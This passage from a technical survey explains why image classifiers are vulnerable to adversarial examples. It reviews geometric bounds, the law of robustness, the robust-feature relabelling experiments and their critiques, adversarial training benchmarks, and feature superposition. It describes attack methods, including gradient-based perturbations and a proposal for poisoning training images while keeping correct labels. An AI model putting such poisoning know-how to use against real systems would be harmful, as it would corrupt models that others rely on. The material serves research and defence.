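Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption. Their measurements rule out a strict version of it, in which the slope at the image predicts how far the score will move, but not a weaker one, in which following the initial gradient still raises the loss. The total change in the loss depends on the average gradient along the line from the original image to the altered one. That average can still point partly in the initial gradient's direction even when many of the gradient's entries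 change greatly along the way. The success of a method that uses only the initial gradient suggests that this often happens.

Networks that Sotoudeh and Thakur trained to resist perturbations crossed up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance. The robust networks were therefore more linear, which doesn't fit easily with the claim that networks are "too linear". The result makes sense if a network's steepness matters more than its number of bends.

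### Errors on concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) looked for a cause in the data rather than in the network. Their task is to classify points in 500 dimensions by which of two concentric spheres they lie on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. A point's distance from the centre determines its class, so nobody has to judge whether a perturbation has changed the class.

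A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet searches that started from random points on the inner sphere and stayed on it found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The errors were therefore extremely rare but close to almost every point on the sphere. They also lay among the data, whereas the boundary tilting explanation places adversarial examples just off it.

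Their theorem shows that any classifier with errors on the inner sphere must have them nearby. If it misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of that sphere in $d$ dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi_N^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt d},$$

where $\Phi_N^{-1}(q)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $q$. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this gives $2.33/22.4\approx0.10$. For an error rate of one in a million it gives 0.21. Making the classifier ten thousand times as accurate only about doubles the distance.

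This happens because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near its equator. The errors are furthest from the other points, on average, if they form a single cap around one pole. On the 500-dimensional sphere, each coordinate of a random point has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{500}\approx0.045$, so a cap that holds 1% of the surface must extend from the pole, at height 1, down to a height of 0.10. Most points lie close to the equator, at height 0, so they are a short distance from the cap.

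Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data. At the error rates they could measure, the distances were always close to the best that the theorem allows. But adversarial examples were avoidable in this task, because a network with squared activations made no errors when trained on an unlimited supply of new points. The same network trained on a million points made no errors on 20 million test points but still had adversarial examples. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors in the trained ReLU networks.

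The theorem applies to every classifier for this task, whether its weights are random or trained. It limits the distance to the nearest error but does not give the direction. It also does not imply that adversarial examples transfer between classifiers, because two classifiers could have their errors in caps at opposite poles, and a step towards one cap would then lead away from the other.

The bound is also weaker for natural images, because they differ from spheres in shape. A sphere is equally wide in all directions, while images of handwritten digits vary mostly along about 100 of their 784 dimensions. Errors at the far end of the widest direction can therefore be a long way from most images. For example, one constructed set contains 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average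 distance of only 1.3. So the geometry of the digits does not force errors to be as close as they are in practice.

A network that another team had trained on adversarial digits offers more direct evidence. Its error rate was 1.4%, twice that of the ordinary network, but the estimated distance to its nearest errors was 5.0. The true distance may be smaller, because a search can miss the closest error. Still, robustness apparently improved without any gain in accuracy. On the spheres, the theorem makes this nearly impossible for networks that already match its bound.

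### The law of robustness

In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke proved a bound that depends on how closely a model fits its training data. Up to constants and a logarithmic factor, their law of robustness is

$$L\gtrsim\gamma\sqrt{\frac{m\,d}{p}},$$

where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant, $m$ the number of training examples, $d$ the number of inputs and $p$ the number of weights. The quantity $\gamma$ measures how far the model's training error falls below the noise in the labels. With about $m$ weights a model can fit the data, but it needs about $md$ to fit them smoothly.

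The theorem assumes that the model depends smoothly on its weights, which must not be extremely large, and that the labels contain noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) also states the condition on the inputs, isoperimetry. For any bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$,

$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(x)]|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the distribution of the inputs. In other words, a function that is not steep takes nearly the same value at almost every input. High-dimensional spheres have this property, and mixtures of such distributions also satisfy the theorem.

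A smooth function is nearly constant on these inputs, so its chance of matching the noise in $m$ labels is roughly $\exp(-m d\gamma^2/L^2)$, ignoring constants. Adjusting $p$ weights gives roughly $\exp(p)$ functions, ignoring a logarithmic factor. For one of them to match the noise, $p$ must be at least about $md\gamma^2/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

The argument requires label noise because, as *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* explains, a single smooth function might otherwise fit any amount of data perfectly. The assumption is realistic, since around 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. The paper also proves a version for neural networks that does not assume isoperimetry. This version's bound is of order $\sqrt{m/p}$, without the factor $\sqrt d$ that made high dimension important.

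For a million photographs with 150,528 values each and a network with 60 million weights, $\sqrt{md/p}$ is about 50, but the constants in the law make the bound much smaller. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026), which proves the law again and extends it to models with several outputs, gives a version with an explicit factor of 1/512. Even with $\gamma=c=1$ and no logarithm, its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is below 0.1. If the images have a length of about 1, a classifier whose output goes from −1 to 1 between two images 1.4 apart already needs a constant above 1.4. The law is therefore much more informative about how the required number of weights grows with the data than about how steep a particular network is.

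The result applies to any weights that fit the training data closely enough, including weights found by training, but its proof does not take the training process into account. It also does not predict which perturbations will succeed, because the network's output may change most steeply at an input far from any photograph.

### Networks with random weights

A theorem by Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, identifies a small perturbation that changes a network's classification. The theorem covers convolutional networks with two classes and random weights drawn from a normal distribution, as they might be before training. The number of layers must be fixed, and their width must not grow too much from one to the next. The activation function must be smooth, which excludes the ReLU but allows smooth versions of it.

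Under these conditions, for any input whose values all lie between -1 and 1, one step along the gradient has at least a 95% chance of changing the network's answer. If most of the input's values are not close to zero, the step's length is of order $\|x\|/\sqrt d$. For an image with $d = 150{,}528$ values, that is about 0.26% of the image's length, multiplied by a constant that depends on the architecture. The order cannot be much smaller, because even a single random weighted sum usually needs a step of this order to change sign. Earlier theorems established similar results for random fully connected networks, including ones with ReLUs.

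The main idea of the proof combines three facts that hold with high probability. The network's score is at most some constant $A$ in size. Its gradient at the input has a length of at least some constant $G$. Within a distance of $2A/G$, the gradient changes by at most $G/3$, so its length stays above $2G/3$. Following the gradient for that distance therefore moves the score by at least

$$\frac{2A}{G}\times\frac{2G}{3}=\frac{4A}{3},$$

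which is more than enough to change its sign. For these random networks, the premise of near-linear behaviour is thus a proven fact. The same cannot be assumed after training, which changes both the scores and the gradients. Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements show how far the gradient of a trained network can change over a short distance.

Random weights also cannot explain why adversarial perturbations transfer between networks. In Daniely and Mehalel's setting, the weights of the last layer are as likely to be positive as negative, so a step computed for one random network is as likely to raise the score of another, drawn independently, as to lower it. Yet the perturbations of 2013 transferred between trained networks that had no training digits in common, and between networks of different designs. When Szegedy and colleagues changed both the layer sizes and the half of the training data,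 the lengthened perturbations still caused error rates of 22% in one direction and 50% in the other. Those networks had learned from the same kind of data, which suggests that transfer arises from regularities in the data, such as features that help to predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

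## Adversarial examples as predictive but fragile patterns in the data

Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples, and their transfer between networks, to predictive features of the data that a small perturbation can reverse. A classifier trained only for accuracy learns these features along with the ones people use. An adversarial perturbation works by changing features that normally help the network answer correctly. It transfers because separately trained networks learn many of the same features.

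### Useful features and robust features

A feature $f$ is useful if its correlation with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y\cdot f(x)]$, is above zero, and $\rho$-useful if the correlation is at least $\rho>0$.

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if it still correlates with the label after an adversary has picked the worst allowed perturbation for every input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma.$$

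Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations, such as those of Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$, and "inf" is the lowest value they can produce. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma\ge0$. It points towards the right class on average for normal images, but not under attack.

Suppose a classifier separates dogs ($y=+1$) from cats ($y=-1$) using two numbers. The first describes ear shape and averages 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second describes a faint texture and averages 0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.05. With both features rescaled to unit variance, the correlation with the label is 0.71 for ear shape and 0.89 for texture, so texture is the more useful feature. If an adversary can shift either number by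 0.2, the correlation for ear shape falls to 0.57. For texture it becomes −0.89, because the average dog now has the texture of the average cat.

### Rebuilding images from robust features

In their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile patterns from CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. They began with a robust network, which they had trained on perturbed images. Its second-to-last layer turns an image $x$ into a list of features $g(x)$. For each training image $x$, the researchers took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent to solve

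$$\min_{x_r}\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|.$$

The researchers gave the rebuilt image $x_r$ the same label as $x$. Anything left over from the random starting image has no systematic connection with that label, so only the robust network's features should help predict it. They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they also rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's features.

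| Training method and images | Accuracy, no perturbation | Perturbations up to length 0.25 | Perturbations up to length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

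A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of an image, alters each value by about 0.009, a little more than two of the 255 brightness steps.

Changing the training images made an ordinarily trained network partly robust, so the vulnerability that ordinary training produces depends on the dataset. Later tests with larger perturbations found less robustness. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) report that a network trained on such images had only 12.37% accuracy when a strong attack could change each value by 4/255. In a replication reported in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), accuracy fell from 42.2% at 3/255 to 2.0% at 8/255, while a network with adversarial training had 61.6% accuracy at 8/255.

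Li and colleagues conclude that vulnerability may not come from the data alone. Crawford and colleagues propose that the rebuilt images still contain non-robust features, which a network learns again under ordinary training. As evidence, they rebuilt the images a second time, using the features of the network trained on the first rebuilt set. The new images looked much more like images rebuilt from an ordinary network than like the first rebuilt set.

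### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues designed the second experiment so that only non-robust features would be useful. They first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they chose a target class, either at random or by always taking the next class on the list, so that cats became deer and deer became dogs. They added a perturbation of length at most 0.5 to make the network classify the image as the target class, and changed the label to match. They then trained a new network on these relabelled images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

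To a person, nearly all the labels in the new training set look wrong. Someone who learned the classes from the fixed-rule version would call a cat a deer and get every test image wrong. The network trained on that version still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. Training with random targets gave 63.3%, and normal training gave 95.3%. On larger photographs of nine kinds of animal, the network reached 64.4% with the fixed rule, 87.9% with random targets and 96.6% with normal training.

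A training photograph of a cat labelled "deer" contains the shapes of a cat and, in the perturbation, faint patterns that the first network associates with deer. Training can link either of them to the label "deer". An unaltered photograph of a deer contains the shapes of a deer, which were paired with the label "dog" in training, and the faint patterns of a deer, which were paired with "deer". If the network answers "deer", the faint patterns have outweighed the shapes.

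A second network learned from the perturbations how to classify real photographs, which it could not have done if they had exploited only quirks of the first network. The faint patterns must therefore also occur in ordinary images of the target class. This counts against the idea that adversarial examples are just isolated pockets of error, or that they come only from overfitting to chance patterns in the training set.

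Ilyas and colleagues also trained networks of five designs on the fixed-rule images made with one ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from these images were also more vulnerable, after normal training, to adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50. This fits the idea that adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks share non-robust features, although five designs are a small sample.

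Nakkiran (2019) points out in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that an attacker could perturb every training image towards the next class and leave the correct labels in place. By the same reasoning, the trained network should then assign 43.7% of normal images to the previous class, calling cats birds and dogs deer. A developer who looked through that dataset would see ordinary pictures with correct labels.

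*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) suggests instead that the second network in the experiment learns by distillation, copying the first network through its answers. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the result also holds when the two networks have different architectures, so the second cannot simply be recovering the first one's weights. They agree that it copies features, as they had hypothesized, and argue that these features would not help on real images unless they were useful there.

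### Bugs as well as features

A perturbation towards a random class might also shift the robust features that people use slightly towards that class. For example, a robust feature might be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes its correlation with the label, but if every perturbation moves the feature by 0.1 towards the new label, a correlation of 0.1 returns. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage by training a new linear classifier on just ten features from a robust linear classifier.

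Goh's classifier, trained on the images with random targets, reached 23.5% accuracy on normal test images. Robust features therefore explain part of the original 63.3%, and perhaps more than this test can detect, since it used only linear features. With fixed targets, the accuracy was 6.81%, which is below chance. The original 43.7% result is therefore stronger evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% result, even though it is lower.

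Nakkiran showed that some adversarial perturbations contain no useful features at all. The method uses the network under attack, $f$, and ten others of the same design, $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$, trained from different starting weights. For an image with correct label $y$ and target class $t$, it searches for a perturbed image $x'$ that minimises

$$\mathrm{loss}\big(f(x'),t\big)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\mathrm{loss}\big(f_i(x'),y\big).$$

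The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the correct class. With perturbations of length up to 2.5, the attack fooled $f$ on 99.3% of images but made a newly trained network predict the target class on only 1.7%. Standard perturbations of that length transferred on 82.5%.

Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule relabelling experiment with both kinds of perturbation. A network trained on the standard ones classified 33.2% of normal test images correctly. A network trained on the non-transferable ones classified 2.8% correctly and assigned 70.8% to the next class on the list. This second network had learned from the visible shapes, as a person would, because the perturbations contained nothing else to learn.

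A second demonstration uses data that contains no fragile pattern. Each image is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with noise of up to 0.1 on each pixel, and 10% of the images have the wrong label. A linear classifier can separate the classes even if an adversary changes every pixel by 0.9. Yet when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, changes of 0.01 were enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data. Fitting the wrong labels apparently forced its output to change very steeply with its input, much as the law of robustness would suggest.

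Nakkiran also considers the formal definition of a non-robust feature empty, because every dataset has non-robust features under it. A robust feature and a non-robust one can agree on all the data and differ only on perturbed inputs. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition also covers a robust feature mixed with a fragile term unrelated to the label. They argue that their fixed-rule experiment rules out such mixtures as an explanation of their results, because in that case the perturbation would flip only the useless term, and the new network would learn nothing that helps on real photographs.

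In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree that adversarial examples can also come from bugs such as overfitting. They say they never meant to blame the dataset alone, because some architectures might not learn the non-robust features it contains. But they maintain that fixing the bugs will not remove the vulnerability while networks still rely on such features. The dispute is therefore more about how common each kind of adversarial example is, those from bugs and those from non-robust features, than about whether both exist.

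In 2026, Crawford and colleagues measured how strongly adversarial perturbations affect networks other than the one attacked. For each attacked network, they trained four more of the same design from different starting weights and averaged their outputs. They measured how much this average changed between the original and the perturbed image, then divided the change by the typical difference between normal images of the two classes concerned. A score near 1 means the other networks' outputs change as if the image had changed class. A score near 0 means the perturbation exploits a flaw of one network, which the researchers call an adversarial bug.

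In an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful adversarial examples scored below 0.1 when each pixel value could change by at most 1/255. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Most of the smallest perturbations therefore exploit bugs, while standard attacks mostly change shared features when larger changes are allowed. The score doesn't distinguish between causes, so a flaw that four networks share because of their common design would count as a feature of the data.

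Two further results support the distinction. Perturbations built by Nakkiran's method usually stopped working after small random rotations, crops, flips and colour changes, and the network gave the correct answer again in about 86% of cases. After the same changes, standard perturbations still produced their target class in about 95% of cases. Crawford and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At 1/255 it cut the share of low-scoring examples from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average length of the perturbation needed to change shared features stayed at 0.38. A training method can therefore reduce bugs without making the features more robust.

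### What the fragile features are like

A feature that predicts labels well may be of little use for anything else. Li and colleagues trained networks on images rebuilt from robust or non-robust features. They used ordinary classification and three tasks that needed no labels: matching altered versions of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned and compared its accuracy with that of a network trained on normal images for the same task.

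On CIFAR-10, robust features retained at least 79.1% of the normal accuracy on every task, while non-robust features retained as little as 30.7%. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained on different tasks, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. This suggests that these features capture much less of an image's content than the word "feature" might imply. It does not contradict the relabelling result, which concerns only predicting labels.

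Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that many non-robust features are small parts of patterns that people do recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. They trained networks on relabelled images, where only non-robust features should predict the label, and tested them on images rebuilt from robust networks, where only robust features should. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should do no better than chance.

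Relabelling by a fixed rule guards against Goh's leak. With this method, accuracy on nine kinds of animal was 21.8% to 24.4%, about twice the 11.1% expected by chance. On CIFAR-10 it was only 11.1% to 14.3%, compared with 10% by chance, so the evidence there is weak. The overlap could also arise from how the network stores features, and the explanation based on superposition starts from this possibility.

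### Training against non-robust features

Adversarial training discourages non-robust features by changing the objective. In place of the loss on each image, it minimises the loss under the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}\mathrm{loss}\big(\Phi(x+\delta,w),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Each step of adversarial training first searches for a perturbation that raises the loss for the current weights, then uses gradient descent to adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. The search usually uses projected gradient descent, which takes several small steps along the gradient and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the allowed set. Johnson and Rim (2026) explain in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* that with $K$ search steps, training takes roughly $K$ times as much computation as usual. They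 still treat the method as the standard for comparison because it has withstood attacks adapted to it, while many other defences have failed.

The example of ear shape and texture shows why making a classifier more robust can make it less accurate. If the two numbers are independent and normally distributed within each class, the most accurate classifier weights each by its class average divided by its variance, which is 1 for ear shape and $0.1/0.0025=40$ for texture. This classifier is right 98.7% of the time on unaltered inputs, but only 9% of the time if an adversary can move the pair of numbers a distance of 0.2.

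For data of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues derive what robust training learns, using a slightly simplified form of the problem. It keeps the class averages but replaces each variance $s^2$ with a larger one,

$$s_r^2=\frac{s^2}{2}+\frac1\lambda+\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{\lambda}+\frac{s^4}{4}},$$

where $\lambda$ becomes smaller as the allowed perturbations grow. With $\lambda=10$, for instance, the variances become 1.19 and 0.117, and the weights become 0.84 and 0.85. Accuracy under attack rises from 9% to 79%, but accuracy on unaltered inputs drops from 98.7% to 86%, because the classifier now makes little use of a texture that really did help to tell dogs from cats. The trade-off is not universal. Ilyas and colleagues also describe artificial data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but only robust training finds it.

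In practice, making a model more robust usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 94.1% to 87.8%. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and still finds a substantial drop in accuracy, so differences in architecture do not explain it.

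Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. The common test is AutoAttack, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes as a set of four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent, one searches for a nearby class boundary, and one works without gradients. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, *VanillaBench* lists a model called MeanSparse Swin-L with 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% accuracy on unaltered images, among the strongest results for that dataset. Attacks on ImageNet are customarily limited to changing each pixel value by at most 4/255.

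The customary limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. *Auto-ART* (2026) uses a March 2026 copy of the public ranking RobustBench, where a 2021 model has 66.10% robust accuracy and 88.74% accuracy on unaltered images. The best result is higher, since *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a larger, newer network in first place. Small networks do worse. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports robust accuracy of 49.40% for one recent training method on CIFAR-10, and 24.30% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

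These scores apply only to the stated perturbation size. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy fell from 46.95% at 8/255 to 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. Crawford and colleagues found that the perturbation needed to change shared features had an average length of 0.38 without adversarial training and 1.61 with it. At 32/255, their robust network classified only 1.4% of images correctly, and nearly all the successful attacks changed features that its sister networks also used.

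## Adversarial examples as interference between overlapping features

A small perturbation can reverse a feature both because the feature's pattern in the image is faint and because of how the network stores it. A network can store more features than a layer has dimensions if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Changing one feature then slightly changes the values the network computes for others. On this account, an adversarial perturbation makes small changes to many unrelated features whose overlaps all shift the output in the same direction.

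### How features share dimensions

The explanation assumes that a network represents each feature as a direction in its hidden state. If feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ of length 1 and is present with strength $a_i$, the hidden state is $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$. A later layer can read off feature $j$ by taking the dot product of $h$ with $v_j$:

$$v_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

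The first term is the feature's true strength, and the second is interference from the other features. Each $v_j\cdot v_i$ is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is zero if they are perpendicular. A layer with $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, so if it stores more than $m$ features, some of them must interfere.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores three features in directions 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a cosine of −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU replaces the negative readings with zero, and the network recovers the features perfectly. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half their actual strength. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features are sparse,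 meaning each is absent from most inputs. Two independent features that each occur in 1% of inputs occur together in only 0.01%.

Large layers have room for many directions that are almost perpendicular. In 512 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.04. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) points out that ResNet-18 computes the logits of 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 numbers. Llama 3 8B, a language model, computes logits for more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 numbers.

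### Many harmless activations

Networks can use a negative bias to suppress small amounts of interference. Suppose a network adds −0.25 to its reading of a target feature and then applies a ReLU. The target is absent from an image, but five other features are active with strength 1, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.04 with the target. Their interference adds up to 0.20. Adding the bias gives −0.05, so the ReLU outputs zero.

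Now an attacker raises 400 further features, which also have a cosine of 0.04 with the target, by 0.05 each. Each adds 0.002 to the reading, for a total of 0.80. The reading rises to 1.00, and the output after the bias is 0.75, although the target is still absent. Raising the target feature by 0.05 would have added only 0.05 to the reading. If the 400 changes had random signs, they would typically have changed the reading by about 0.04, and the output would have stayed at zero.

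Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add that the false activations in one layer become inputs to the next, where they can cause more false activations. They also suggest that adversarial perturbations look like noise because they combine many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

The arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation. Superposition adds a reason for a network to be sensitive to such an odd combination of features. A network can represent more features if they overlap, and the overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs.

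### Varying superposition in a small network

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies a network small enough for researchers to measure every overlap. Its input $x$ is a list of feature strengths, which it compresses into fewer hidden units and then tries to rebuild:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}h+b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. As superposition formed, the network became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, and its vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension.

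A simplified calculation, which ignores the bias and the ReLU, shows why the two should be related. A perturbation of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ can change the reading of feature $j$ by at most

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i (v_i\cdot v_j)^2}.$$

Without overlap, the square root equals 1. If $k$ directions of length 1 are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, it equals $\sqrt{k/m}$. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the same perturbation can therefore change the reading about 2.2 times as much as it could without overlap.

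Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks, each with 100 features and 20 hidden units. They controlled superposition by varying how often each feature was present, from 100% of inputs, where the network did not use superposition, to 10%. They estimated how many features each network stored per dimension from the sum of its squared weights, since a stored feature has a direction of length about 1.

They then perturbed each input by 10% of the average input length, in the direction that most increased the reconstruction error. Vulnerability rose as the features became sparser and the network packed in more of them per dimension. But it dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions along the same line, so vulnerability depends on more than the amount of superposition.

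This comparison has a weakness, because networks trained on sparser data were also tested on sparser data. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have hidden the effect rather than created it, since fewer active features switch on fewer ReLUs to pass a perturbation through. They also repeated the experiment with adversarial training, giving equal weight to the loss on normal and perturbed inputs. At a given level of sparsity, the adversarially trained networks stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. In one pair the researchers examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

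The two experiments show that changing superposition through the data changes robustness, and that training for robustness changes superposition. They do not show that adversarial training works only by reducing superposition, since many of the robust networks were more robust than their features per dimension would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlaps are safer than others.

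### Indirect evidence from ResNet18

In a full-size network, nobody has a list of the true features, so researchers have to estimate them. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break hidden states down into features. It turns a hidden state $h$ into a longer list $z$, most of whose entries are zero, and uses $z$ to rebuild $h$ as a weighted sum of learned directions $d_i$:

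$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h+c),\qquad h'=\sum_i z_i d_i.$$

Training minimises $\|h-h'\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|z_i|$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. Another version drops the second term and keeps only a fixed number of the largest entries of $z$.

Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders of this second kind on ResNet18 networks that classify ImageNet photographs. One network was trained normally, and the others were trained adversarially with perturbations of length up to 1, 3 or 5. With the same number of active entries, the autoencoders rebuilt the hidden states of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis infer that these networks had less superposition, because hidden states are easier to rebuild when they contain fewer features that overlap less.

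The inference is uncertain because reconstruction error does not measure overlap directly. Gorton and Lewis rescaled the hidden states to rule out simple differences in size, and they say they know of no other explanation. But a robust network might also discard detail and use fewer of its dimensions, which would make its hidden states easier to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before. The researchers also could not change superposition directly in ResNet18 to see whether its robustness changed.

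In one study, adversarial images activated more autoencoder features than ordinary images did. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active features rose from 126 to 351 for projected gradient descent, but only to 128 for the one-step fast gradient sign method. Interference would cause such an increase, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary images might also use more features for any unusual input.

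### Predicting a perturbation from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues asked whether the arrangement of features determines which perturbation works. In their artificial task, each input contains evidence for $k$ classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence, so they can calculate whether a perturbation has changed the correct answer. The network compresses the input into $m$ hidden dimensions, $h=W_e x$, and computes the logit for each class $c$ as $w_c\cdot h$.

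To change the answer from class $s$ to class $t$, an attacker needs to raise the logit of $t$ relative to that of $s$. If $v_i$ is the direction in which the network stores input $i$, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the difference between the two logits by

$$\sum_i \delta_i\; v_i\cdot(w_t-w_s).$$

For a perturbation of a given Euclidean length, the change is largest when each $\delta_i$ is proportional to $v_i\cdot(w_t-w_s)$. The best perturbation therefore changes every input whose direction overlaps with $w_t-w_s$, even one that is evidence for a third class.

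Suppose a network stores three classes as directions in two dimensions and reads each class along its own direction. Class 1 has direction $(1,0)$ and class 2 has direction $(0,1)$. If class 3 has direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the best perturbation for changing the answer from class 1 to class 2 changes the inputs for classes 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions −1, 1 and 0. If class 3 instead has direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the proportions are −1, 1 and −1.41. The largest change is then to the evidence for class 3, which is irrelevant to choosing between classes 1 and 2. Both networks have the same number of classes and dimensions, so this difference comes only from how the class directions are arranged.

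The researchers compared this formula with the perturbations that projected gradient descent found. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions, averaged 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 in 30. For random directions it was about 0. The formula gives the best perturbation for any linear network of this form, whether or not its features overlap, so the close match mainly confirms that projected gradient descent found nearly the best perturbation.

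Removing the overlap is a stronger test of whether it causes the vulnerability. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. In networks with two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with one class per dimension to 75.8% with two, 31.0% with three and 11.1% with four. With four classes per dimension but five dimensions, accuracy was 33.5%, so the width of the layer matters too.

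Stevinson and colleagues also forced one class to stay perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then left the inputs for that class unchanged, as the formula predicts.

### From correlations in the data to transfer

Overlap between two features does the most harm when both are active, so training favours separating features that often occur together. Correlations in the data therefore limit which arrangements of features work well. If networks trained from different starting weights end up with similar arrangements as a result, the same perturbations should fool them.

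To test this, Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of their artificial data. In the first, the inputs were independent. In the second, classes came in pairs that tended to be active together. In the third, the classes formed a circle, and each tended to be active with its neighbours. The researchers trained ten networks on each version and compared the cosines between class directions in all 45 pairs of networks.

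With 6 classes in 2 dimensions, the average correlation between two networks' cosines was 0.18 for independent inputs, 0.47 for paired inputs and 0.92 for the circle. Paired inputs raised the correlation less in a larger task with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, where the three figures were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80. Transfer rates followed the same order. In networks with two hidden dimensions, perturbations computed for one network fooled another 5% of the time with independent inputs, 33% with paired inputs and 98% with the circle.

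The networks do not need identical weights for this to happen. If $Q$ rotates every direction in the first network to give the second, the best perturbation for the second is

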